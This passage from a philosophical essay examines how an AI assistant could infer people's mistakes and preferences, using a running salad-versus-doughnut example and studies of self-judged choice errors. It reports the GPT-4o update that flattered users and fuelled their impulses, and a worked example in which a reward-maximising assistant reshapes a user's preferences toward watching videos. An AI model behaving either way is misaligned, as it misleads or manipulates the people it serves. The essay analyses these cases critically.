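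Researchers can at least check which model predicts people's answers better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, did this for comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Instead of adding up the rewards within a clip, as the usual model does, they proposed scoring it by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

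V(start) − (rewards within the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that someone acting perfectly would collect from that state onwards. The probability of preferring one clip to another then depends on the difference between their regrets.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and two clips both begin 5 steps from the goal. In the first, a robot takes 2 steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes 2 steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first 98 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better. The reward functions learned with the regret model also produced behaviour closer to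 what people wanted.

A learner given unlimited comparisons made according to regret can provably recover a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. If comparisons instead follow the usual model, recovery can fail, for example when each clip shows only a single step.

The two models also treat luck differently. In one clip, someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. The usual model predicts that people will like the clip because the outcome is good, whereas the regret model predicts that they will rate it lower because buying the ticket was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how they are asked. But the winner is better off even though buying the ticket was a poor decision. A designer who wants to know what is good for people should therefore ask a different question from one who wants to teach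 good decisions, and they can't choose the right question from predictive accuracy alone.

The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Later researchers have relaxed this assumption by making others. Marklund and Van Roy's learner replaces the perfect V with the viewer's own expectations, but it has to assume how people add those expectations to rewards. Marklund and colleagues confirmed the learner's value in 2025. Xing's 2026 model allows for limited attention but then needs data other than comparisons.

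### Spreading belief over many planners

If no single planner is neutral, a designer might assign probabilities to many planners, update those probabilities on the data, and have her assistant maximise expected reward. The learner that Evans and colleagues built already does this for discount rates and for naive and sophisticated types. Since even rough error models helped in the simulations, a learner that allows for a wide range of plausible biases should often serve people better than one that assumes only noisy rationality.

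Models A and B predict the same choices, so the probabilities the designer gave them won't change, however many lunches the assistant observes. If she gives Model A a probability of q, the doughnut has an expected value of 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q, and the salad has an expected value of 4. The assistant will therefore rank the salad higher if she set q above 0.5, and the doughnut higher if she set it below 0.5.

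If she starts with no opinion and gives every explanation of the behaviour the same probability, the assistant has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Each pair of a reward function and a planner has a counterpart with both signs reversed, which fits the behaviour equally well. The two rewards cancel, so every outcome has an expected reward of zero.

In practice, designers almost entirely rule out the reversed pairs. This assumption seems neutral, because hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all accept that people don't systematically choose what they want least. But it is much too weak to decide between a salad and a doughnut.

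Bernheim gives an example in which even a complete and agreed account of how someone chooses isn't enough to identify their mistakes. Every option has two scores, s and u, and the person takes the option with the highest s among those whose u is above a threshold. Norman says u is how good the option is and s is how noticeable it is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma says s is how good it is and u is how noticeable it is, so people take the best of the options they notice. Felicity thinks people care about both scores and struggle to reconcile them.

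Suppose the doughnut has an s of 9 and a u of 5, the salad has an s of 4 and a u of 8, and the threshold is 3. Norman, Norma and Felicity all predict that the person takes the doughnut. Norman thinks the salad was better for her, Norma thinks the doughnut was, and Felicity thinks she was torn. Reports of happiness might help decide between these interpretations, but Bernheim expects such reports to rise with both scores, because attractive things tend to be noticeable. A designer could give each interpretation a probability of one third, but she would have no better grounds for doing so than for choosing one outright.

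Instead of averaging, the assistant could act only when all its planners agree. If the list included every possible planner, they would never agree, so the designer has to decide which ones to include. A longer list makes the assistant more cautious, and it can also stop the assistant from following choices that the customer makes consistently. Suppose the doughnut is £1.50 cheaper than the salad. The customer now prefers it both a day ahead, by 2.5 to 2, and at the counter, by 7.5 to 4. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the doughnut is better for her. On Model A, the salad is still better, by 4 to 3.5, because she gives the sluggish afternoon half weight on both occasions. An assistant with Model A on its list would therefore not rank the two lunches, even though she prefers the doughnut both times.

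Bernheim would side with the customer. He imagines an economist who claims that Norman really prefers salad but that habit stops him from ordering it in any setting, and he sees no reason to believe this. A defender of Model A can reply that the customer's case is different, because in the middle of the sluggish afternoon she might well say that she wished she had eaten the salad. Adding more planners to the list won't determine whether what she says then should outweigh the answers she gave before lunch.

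## Do people's own judgements about their mistakes settle the matter?

If the customer says during a sluggish afternoon that the doughnut was a mistake, a designer might take her word for it. On this proposal, a choice is a mistake when the person who made it would call it one. The designer would need no theory of well-being and no opinion about impatience, because the customer would supply the standard. Such judgements are also easy to collect. For half a century, researchers have been showing people their own choices, mostly between gambles, and asking whether they stand by them.

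### Changing one's mind about a gamble

Savage reversed his choice between the Allais gambles by applying his own axiom that outcomes common to both options should make no difference to a choice. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would accept this axiom. They had 29 people choose between hypothetical gambles of the Allais kind, then gave those who had broken the axiom an argument for following it and the rest an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

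Twenty-nine people is a small sample, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, point to larger experiments that reached the same result. In one, which used real money, 60 of the 147 people broke the axiom at first and 87 followed it. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following the axiom and 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it, so the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61.

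Some people had broken the axiom in the opposite direction from Allais's pattern. Nobody has tried to justify doing that, and most of these people corrected themselves, so people weren't just agreeing with whatever they had read last. But 65 of the 147 gave a different verdict after one short argument. If a designer asked those 65 whether they had made a mistake, the answer would depend on whether they had read the argument yet.

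### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, some general rules for choosing between gambles, with coloured circles standing for the gambles. One rule was transitivity. Another said that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when C is not on offer. Anyone who endorsed a rule let it determine one of her choices, with money at stake.

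Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule to test whether people would endorse anything an experimenter showed them. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. About 85 per cent endorsed the standard rules, and about 10 per cent endorsed the opposites.

The subjects then made 33 choices between gambles that earlier researchers had used to catch people breaking the rules. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

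| Rule the subject had endorsed and broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (close to Savage's axiom) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the gamble with better odds at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
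| The six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(A few subjects made other changes.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47 per cent as mistaken choices, by the subjects' own standards, and the 13 per cent as mistaken endorsements. The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. The rule about better odds was the most popular, with 90 per cent endorsing it, and it is hard to think of a reason for wanting worse odds. Yet the subjects left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Many of them probably did not see how the rule applied to the gambles, or had lost patience. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

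People's revisions are not always reliable either. When their choices conflicted with one of the opposite rules, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unattractive, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 20 per cent of cases. In an online study of 500 people that tested only independence, participants changed their choices to fit the opposite rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, exactly as often as they did to fit independence. Some people apparently change their choices to fit any rule they have agreed to.

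The online study also tested how well people resist a tempting wrong answer. Participants who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped independence (36 per cent against 17). Those who scored above average dropped it slightly more often than they changed their choices (30 per cent against 27). A designer who counts everyone's verdicts equally will therefore find more mistaken choices than one who trusts only the more reflective people, and the verdicts themselves don't settle whose should count.

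Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated the conflicts as independent, though some subjects supplied many of them, and had given more weight to rules with more test questions. When Bayle and colleagues compared each of the six standard rules with its opposite, people were reliably more willing to change their choices for the standard rule in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about removing an option. Some of these comparisons can show very little because they involve so few conflicts. For example, only 7 conflicts involved the opposite of the rule that one should choose the same way each time.

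They then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the rule about removing an option. This time 78 per cent endorsed the rule, but 51 per cent endorsed its opposite, so at least 29 per cent endorsed both. People who had endorsed and broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference is real, but on the same measure, people in the original laboratory experiment corrected 71 per cent of their violations of the standard rule.

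Bayle and colleagues suggest that people recognise violations of simple rules as mistakes but miss violations of complicated ones. They also interpret the persistent violations of independence as a considered rejection of it. Both explanations fit someone who looks at the conflict and doesn't resolve it. To choose between them, a designer has to make an assumption about the planner, namely how well people understand the question.

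*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both kinds of experiment involve some sort of education or "preaching". Slovic and Tversky's subjects read arguments about particular gambles, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's saw general rules and then their own inconsistencies. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood the full implications of the rule and of her choices. The definition itself therefore refers to what she would do if better informed, and they use the revision screen to estimate this.

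### Question order, blind spots and culture

Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons not to rely on people's assessments of their own rationality. One is that the values people report depend on the order of the questions, as Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found in 1983. Their title, *The Norm of Even-Handedness in Surveys as in Life*, suggests why. Someone who has just said that one side may do something feels she should let the other side do it too.

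This need not be a failure of reasoning, since the earlier question may remind her of something she thinks is important, which would make her later answer the better one. Or it may push her to be consistent in a way she would not otherwise care about. Either way, a designer who asks about lunch has to ask some question first, and a customer who has just described her plans for her health will probably judge the doughnut more harshly than one who has just described her favourite meals.

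Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. If the customer has a weak imagination, as in Model B, she may not know it, and she may see nothing wrong with the order for salad when she looks back on it. So her judgement would be least useful for the errors she can't detect.

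The evidence about culture bears less directly on the proposal. Joan Miller (1984) compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences, which she traced to different ideas of what a person is rather than to differences in information. Her subjects were not judging whether their own choices had been mistakes. A designer who lets each person judge her own choices can also accept that an American and an Indian will judge similar choices differently. Variation between cultures is a greater problem for a designer who fills in missing judgements with other people's.

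The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to people's verdicts on their own choices, since what someone would say about her choices is part of her behaviour. Suppose the customer says "I shouldn't have had that" as she finishes the doughnut. She may be reporting a mistake, or she may be saying what people in her office say after eating doughnuts. Most of us can usually tell which, but we use what we already believe about people to do so.

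### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps the designer should ask what the person wants her preferences to be like, rather than asking about single choices. Armstrong, writing separately, suggests using these meta-preferences to decide which of a person's inconsistencies are errors. Someone's favourite film may depend on his mood. If he wants to keep his moods, but with more control over them and without the worst ones, then his changing taste in films is not an error. Similarly, a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose does not have circular preferences, even if she spends a lot on fares.

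The customer could have a meta-preference of this kind about lunch. If she likes being someone who plans sensibly and sometimes gives in, neither the salad nor the doughnut is a mistake. If she wishes she could stick to her plans, the doughnut is a mistake. But meta-preferences can vary as much as ordinary ones, and she may want to be spontaneous at the counter and disciplined at home. The designer must then either choose when to ask her or look for a still higher-order preference, which could vary in the same way.

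DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives a more definite answer about Joe, the cafeteria customer who wavers between cake and fruit. Suppose Joe is committed to his health. He cares about it, thinks he has good reasons to, and does not reconsider whenever he sees a cake. He knows the relevant facts about nutrition and has chosen a pattern of eating that suits his commitment. His values-based preferences are the ones he expresses by following this plan, and eating cake is normally an error by his own standards if it breaks the plan.

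DesRoches allows three exceptions. A healthy plan usually permits some cake. Joe may reconsider and give up his commitment. And he may meet a temptation so strong that he would still choose to give in after considering what would happen if he gave in to every temptation of that strength.

The figures for the salad and the doughnut show how this last test works. Suppose the customer has 100 lunches ahead of her. At the counter, she values today's lunch at the counter figures (6 for the doughnut, 4 for the salad) and each of the other 99 at the day-ahead figures (1 and 2). A doughnut every day is then worth 6 + 99 × 1 = 105 to her, and a salad every day is worth 4 + 99 × 2 = 202. A doughnut today followed by 99 salads is worth 6 + 99 × 2 = 204, which explains why she is tempted. But if she reasons this way every day, she will eat 100 doughnuts, which she values less than 100 salads even when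 she is at the counter.

A doughnut that gave a pleasure of 12 instead of 10, with the same discomfort as in Model A, could pass the test. It would be worth 8 at the counter and 2 a day ahead. A doughnut every day would be worth 8 + 99 × 2 = 206, so she could endorse giving in every time.

This is the best case for relying on the person's own judgement, because she endorses the salad plan both at home and at the counter. Yet the calculation comes out the same under Models A and B. Under Model B, 100 doughnuts are worth 600 and 100 salads only 400 once the distortion is removed, and she prefers the salads in both places because she can't imagine future pleasures at full strength.

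DesRoches assumes that Joe is properly informed and exercises good judgement when he makes his plan. A designer who accepts Model B can therefore say that the customer's plan doesn't meet this condition, since weak imagination is poor judgement, while a designer who accepts Model A will say that it does. The customer's endorsement of the plan can't settle their disagreement, because they also disagree about whether she was exercising good judgement when she endorsed it.

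DesRoches treats the satisfaction of values-based preferences only as evidence that Joe is better off, and doesn't say what Joe's well-being consists in. He also admits that the account applies only to people who have a relevant commitment. Many of the subjects who broke the independence rule probably had no commitment about gambles.

The best-known standard of this kind comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge*. They hold that officials who influence people's choices, for instance by moving fruit to the front of a cafeteria, should aim to make those people better off "as judged by themselves". The phrase doesn't specify when people are to judge. In advance, the customer would favour a nudge towards salad. At the counter she might resent it, and that afternoon she might be grateful for it. A week later, if the peak-end rule governs her memory, she might remember the doughnut as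 the better lunch. Sunstein has acknowledged that some people would be content with whichever outcome officials had nudged them towards, so the standard leaves officials several options.

| | Meta-preferences | Values-based preferences | "As judged by themselves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person judges | whenever someone asks what she wants her preferences to be like | away from the moment of choice, while making or reviewing a plan | before the nudge or after it |
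| What she knows | whatever she knows when asked | the relevant facts, such as those about nutrition | whatever the evaluator tells her or assumes she knows |
| Who sets these conditions | the designer | the theorist, who defines what counts as a commitment and a good plan | the official who evaluates the nudge |

### Whether an actual verdict is different

A designer might begin by letting customers decide which of their choices were mistakes, then accept a verdict only from a customer who knows about nutrition, has thought about her plan and is not standing in front of a cake. These conditions are much the same as the ones Harsanyi set for true preferences, though less demanding, so the designer now has a version of the informed-desire test. It is closer to what Fumagalli calls informed preferences than to ideal ones, because an ordinary person can meet the conditions.

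The obvious reply is that people's actual verdicts are their own and not, like hypothetical ones, somebody else's guess. Savage did change his mind, without having to become a different person, so nobody had to speculate about what a wiser Savage would have said. Thoma's worry that hypothetical preferences may have nothing to do with what someone now wants therefore doesn't arise. DesRoches can say something similar, since he takes Joe's commitment to be a real feature of Joe's psychology and not a preference Joe would have under better conditions.

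The reply works well for a person who has looked at a choice, called it a mistake and still thinks so, such as an addict who has asked a clinic for help. An assistant that refuses to order drugs for him can rely on his own judgement, without appealing to what an imaginary, better-informed version of him would want.

But people judge few of their choices in this way. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had an average of six conflicts to review in a session of about an hour, and some seem to have tired of it. An assistant that plans someone's routes, meals and reading could not ask her about every choice. It would have to predict what she would say if asked, so it would be relying on a hypothetical verdict. Its designer would also have to specify which question it should imagine asking, and when.

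When a person has given several actual verdicts, someone still has to choose among them. One way to limit the designer's influence is to accept only verdicts that the person keeps when the questions are reordered or after hearing an opposing argument. In the experiment with 147 people, 54 followed Savage's axiom both times and 28 broke it both times, so 82 people kept their verdict after one opposing argument. For the other 65, the assistant would leave the matter open, much as Bernheim and Rangel leave options unranked. This is a sensible precaution, but many informed-desire theorists were also looking for verdicts that people keep after criticism.

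The proposal isn't neutral between theories of well-being either. In the happiness survey, few Cornell students thought they were mistaken when they chose something other than what they expected to make them happier, and a designer who lets people's own judgements settle the matter must accept their view. Hedonists and objective-list theorists could use such judgements as evidence, for instance about whether a student had misjudged how a job would feel, but neither could treat them as final.

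Even when someone firmly judges that she made a mistake, her judgement may not be about her own good. For example, she might sincerely think it was a mistake to keep £50 that she could have given to a flood appeal.

### When the learner influences the verdict

So far the customer's verdict has been her own, even if the designer chose when to ask for it. But an assistant that talks to her every day may also change that verdict. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help form the preferences they learn from. They write that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a single weekend. If the system then asks the listener whether the weekend was well spent, she may sincerely say yes.

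Asking people about their preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran draw on research showing that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. An assistant that asks the customer to confirm her choice of salad every morning might gradually produce the commitment to health that DesRoches wanted it to find.

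Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system could have a reason to change people in this way. Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure that it knows the customer's reward function. If it leaves her alone, she will get outcomes worth 10. It could instead turn her into someone who wants only to watch videos, which it can supply without limit. Measured by her present reward function, that life would be worth 9. But the assistant gives a probability of 1 per cent to another reward function, which agrees with the first as long as it leaves her alone and assigns 200 to the life of videos. The expected value of changing her is

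0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91,

which is more than 10. An assistant that maximised expected reward would therefore change her, although it was almost certain that she would be worse off by the standard of what she wants now.

Her behaviour afterwards would not reveal whether the assistant had overridden her reward function. She may be rational, with a reward function that values videos very highly once she has started watching them. Or her reward function may never have changed, and the assistant has overridden it. Both explanations predict that she watches videos and says she is glad to. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly, so a designer must already know the reward function to apply the definition.

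The definition includes no natural starting point, so, as they point out, failing to make an irrational person rational also counts as overriding her. An assistant could then take over the customer's lunch orders and describe this as serving her reward function better than she does.

Kanwal and Tran would rather govern how preferences change than satisfy people's current preferences. They want the changes to be coherent, well grounded in fact, protected against manipulation and "reflectively endorsed". Protection against manipulation would rule out the life of videos. Asking the customer whether she endorsed the change would not be enough, since she would endorse it afterwards. She might object beforehand, but people also object beforehand to changes that turn out well, such as coming to enjoy exercise. The designer has to decide whether to ask her before or after the change, and what to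 tell her first about the life she has not yet lived.

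## What could make non-neutral assumptions legitimate?

A designer can't decide neutrally when to ask the customer for her verdict or what to tell her beforehand. Whether the designer is entitled to make these decisions is a separate question. An assumption is neutral if someone can adopt it without taking a view on what is good for people, and legitimate if someone is entitled to apply it to others, whether or not it is neutral.

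A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is not neutral between people who care most about safety and people who want to get home sooner. Yet many drivers who would have preferred 40 accept that an elected council may set it. An assumption can also be neutral without being legitimate. An app might read a woman's private messages to find out whether she has the wrong opening hours for her destination, then correct her route. She never agreed to this, even though the correction doesn't depend on any assumption about what is good for her.

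Legitimacy is also different from being right. A stranger at the next table might be right that the customer would be better off with the salad, but he isn't entitled to swap her plate. A trainer she has hired to keep her to her plans is entitled to insist on the salad, even if Model B is true and the doughnut would have been better for her.

Developers need a legitimate basis for their assumptions because they have to act even when they can't be neutral. An economist can leave the salad and the doughnut unranked, but an assistant that orders lunch must choose one or leave the customer hungry.

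### An update that users liked

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by doing whatever users approve of. OpenAI came close to this with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

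A useful signal can lead training to favour flattery if it has too much weight. In a made-up example, an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight w, the honest reply wins when 8 + 5w > 6 + 9w, which is when w is below 0.5. Above 0.5, training favours the flattering reply.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the release on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

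A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when she read it, which is weak evidence about how a month of such replies will affect her. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It named risks such as emotional over-reliance but did not report how many people the GPT-4o update had harmed, so we don't know how far users' approval diverged from their interests. The case doesn't favour any theory of well-being. A hedonist could expect the flattery to eventually make users miserable, an informed-desire theorist could expect users to reject it once they understood it, and an objective-list theorist could object to the loss of honesty.

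OpenAI overruled some testers' doubts when it launched the update, and later overruled users' favourable ratings when it withdrew it. It could at least defend the withdrawal by citing the guidelines for model behaviour that it had already published, which discouraged sycophancy.

### Asking the person to decide

The most direct way for a designer to gain the right to correct someone's choices is to ask for her consent. The customer could tell the assistant to hold her to orders she places the day before, to check her arithmetic when she compares prices, and to leave her taste in music alone. Similarly, a patient's consent entitles a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault, even if they don't share a theory of well-being.

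Consent can also make it legitimate for the assistant to act on Model A, even though her lunches can't show whether Model A or Model B is true. If she authorises this, the assistant may keep the salad order even if Model B is true, because she has accepted the risk of being wrong about herself.

OpenAI adopted a version of this idea in September 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an assistant that takes actions in the world should work like a consultant with an agreed scope of work. It may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement about what it does, which subgoals it pursues and what costs it incurs.

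If agreement is implicit and the customer has never mentioned lunch, the assistant must infer from her behaviour what she would agree to, and it needs assumptions about her errors to do so. Explicit agreement avoids this, but few people would read through a list of planners before ordering a sandwich, and those who leave the settings alone get the designer's defaults.

She may also change her mind about the agreement. She might tell the assistant in the evening to refuse her any doughnuts, then tell it at noon the next day to forget what she said. If it obeys, the agreement protects her very little from temptation. If it refuses, its designer needs a reason for giving last night's instruction more authority than today's. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published guidelines for its models, a user's later message normally replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. This is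 sensible when someone is editing a letter, but taken literally, it would always put what she says at the doughnut counter ahead of what she decided the night before.

The conditions for informed consent are much weaker than Harsanyi's conditions for true preferences. The customer needs to know roughly what the assistant will do, and nobody may deceive or pressure her. These conditions can hold in everyday life. This is one reply to a possible objection that requiring consent to be informed brings back the informed-desire test.

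### Rules that people who disagree could accept

Developers can't get every user's consent to every default, and some users will object to whatever they choose. Political philosophers face the same problem with laws. Many of them look for a public justification, which gives everyone who must live under a rule a reason to accept it, even if they disagree about how to live. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in 2020. He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, which doesn't require identifying the true morality first. He and Geoff Keeling developed the approach in a 2025 paper on alignment as the fair treatment of claims. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly describes alignment as justified governance and treats people's preferences as evidence rather than the final standard.

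Many rules for a lunch assistant could pass this test. For example, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists all have reason to want honest information about allergens. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a fixed minimum for all AI systems of competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that minimum, they would let systems adopt a wide range of legitimate trade-offs between values. The minimum would forbid an assistant to pretend that the doughnuts have sold out, but would not settle whether it should recommend one.

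The fact that most people prefer something is not enough to justify it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine that most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. The copyright holders could still reasonably reject a rule that allowed it, so a fair procedure might give them a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of slur, a system trained on the majority view will do harm no matter how many raters there are.

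The main difficulty is that rules everyone can accept tend not to settle even what someone should have for lunch. One could try to extend them by asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Suppose the two models describe two kinds of customer, and the values without distortion measure how well each customer fares. An assistant that holds everyone to the salad then gives each customer 4, while one that follows their choices at the counter gives Model A customers 2 and Model B customers 6.

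If 40 per cent fit Model A, following the counter choices gives an average of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone and would therefore prefer that rule. Rawls gave priority to whoever ends up worst off, so by his reasoning holding everyone to the salad looks better, since nobody then gets less than 4. The disagreement therefore continues behind the veil, between these two ways of choosing. Nobody could learn the 40 per cent figure from people's lunch choices either. Comparing the rules this way also treats one person's 4 as equal to another's, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think needs separate justification.

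Agreement behind a veil is also hypothetical, so Thoma's worry about hypothetical preferences applies here too: why should what I would accept without knowing who I am bind me now? Developers could instead hold real deliberations, though the participants may fail to agree. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could help by comparing principles and restating a conflict from several points of view, but it also warns that alignment itself can induce consensus. If everyone deliberates with the help of the same chatbot, their agreement may partly reflect its training.

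### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its social role, rather than to satisfy preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We already judge people this way. For example, a good librarian finds the book a reader asked for, mentions a better one and keeps the request private.

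They suggest several standards for a general-purpose assistant. It should not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it should help her make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. Her values may take priority over her immediate request, but she must remain free to change them without being manipulated. It should also respect other people, for instance by refusing to help her harm them.

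A practical advantage of this approach is that developers already partly follow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters who compare two chatbot answers usually judge them against criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. On this account, the raters' choices are data about a standard, and developers don't have to find a true reward function in anyone's head. The assistant must still learn what users want, but its designer no longer has to infer how it should treat them from those wants alone.

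But the answer depends on which role the assistant has. A waiter brings the doughnut without comment, a dietitian asks about it, and a friend might do either. A developer that decides its product is more like a dietitian than a waiter has already decided how much health should count. Traditional roles can also be a poor guide. For a long time, many people thought that a good secretary did not contradict her boss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that social norms can be oppressive and that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is. Role-based norms therefore need something like public justification, though people may agree more easily about one role than about the whole of a good life.

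### Enlarging the menu

Sugden would have economists stop judging people's choices and ask what people are able to choose. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, sets out this position and criticises it. An opportunity set contains all the options open to a person, described so that she must take exactly one. By Sugden's opportunity criterion, set X gives her more opportunity than set Y if

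- X contains every option in Y, and
- X also contains something else that she might conceivably want to choose.

More opportunity is better for the customer, whether or not her choices are consistent. A café that sells salads and doughnuts improves her position by adding noodles, even if she takes whatever is at the front. The economist therefore needs no planner, no undistorted values and no theory of what her mistakes are. This suits Sugden's social contract approach, in which economists advise citizens rather than governments. On his view, a responsible person treats all her past, present and future actions as her own, so the customer can accept both ordering the salad and taking the doughnut as things she chose to do.

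The criterion can't rank two sets unless one contains the other. If the café replaces doughnuts with noodles, each menu has something the other lacks, so neither offers more opportunity. Even a menu of fifty dishes doesn't rank above a menu with only a salad if the salad isn't among the fifty. Ten dishes can make 1,023 different menus, and the criterion ranks only about 11 per cent of the possible pairs, even if the customer might want any of the ten.

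Fumagalli doubts that anyone can fill these gaps without reintroducing preferences. If we measured opportunity by counting options, a menu of nine kinds of glazed doughnut would offer more than a menu of a salad, a curry and a soup. To say that the shorter menu is more varied, one has to know which differences matter to people. Sugden accepts that nobody can measure opportunity directly and thinks economists should not try. Fumagalli replies that a government choosing between two policies often needs to know which offers more opportunity.

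He also questions whether more opportunity is always good. Choosing takes effort, and a recovering addict may be worse off with the drug within reach. Extra options can also harm people when their decisions affect one another. Two friends who always split the bill both order pasta, which costs £10 and is worth £12 to each of them, so each gains £2. Then the restaurant adds a steak that costs £30 and is worth £24 to each. Each friend does better by ordering the steak, whatever the other orders, because the other pays half the price. They both order it and lose £6 each.

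Fumagalli's objection about self-constraint is his most telling, at least for someone designing an assistant. People often restrict their later options on purpose, by leaving the credit card at home or asking a friend to hide the cigarettes. Sugden gives no value to a present opportunity to restrict one's future opportunities, and regards the cases where such restraint seems responsible as exceptional. Fumagalli thinks they are common, and sees no reason to privilege the self who acts over the self who plans. If he is right, Sugden's criterion isn't neutral about the customer's lunch, because it favors what she wants at the counter over what she planned beforehand.

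Thoma adds that economists can accept Sugden's case against hidden, consistent preferences and still judge options, since on her reading Bernheim and Rangel's method does so without assuming such preferences. A developer has another reason to want more than the criterion provides, because it ranks menus and doesn't help an assistant that has to pick one dish from a menu.

### An assistant that notices the pattern

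Suppose an assistant has noticed that the customer orders salads in advance but takes doughnuts at the counter. It can recommend a lunch, hide the doughnuts on her phone's menu, or override her by cancelling an order.

| | Recommend | Hide | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | yes, if she wants advice | only if she has asked it to | within limits she has set and can withdraw |
| Public justification | yes, with honest reasons | only under a published rule, with an obvious way to see everything | hardly ever, for a choice as harmless as this |
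| Role-based norms | yes, but without claiming to know which lunch is best | no, for a general assistant | only at her request |
| Opportunity criterion | yes, if every option stays open | no, if she can no longer order one | no |

All four answers allow the assistant to tell her what it has noticed, unless she has told it to keep quiet. The wording still needs some care, because "you broke your plan eight times" suggests that she did something wrong, while "you changed your mind eight times" describes the same fortnight without suggesting it.

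Hiding is harder to judge than it appears in the table. Any app that shows three dishes out of two hundred hides the rest in a sense. If the customer can scroll down to the doughnuts, her actual opportunities are unchanged, but she may not know the doughnuts are there. Fumagalli notes that measures of actual and perceived opportunity diverge, and Sugden's definition alone doesn't specify which a designer should protect. On the other three answers, the reason for the list's order matters, so moving doughnuts down because the customer asked for help is different from moving them down because the café earns more on salads.

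The answers differ most sharply if she asked last night for a block on doughnuts and now demands a doughnut. Under the consent answer, whether the block stays depends on whether she agreed to one that she couldn't lift at once. Someone following the opportunity criterion would lift it. A good human assistant would probably remind her once and then fetch the doughnut, though a sponsor helping someone stay off alcohol would act differently. People with different ideas of the good life could accept a rule that enforces short, voluntary blocks, since those who dislike them need never set one up.

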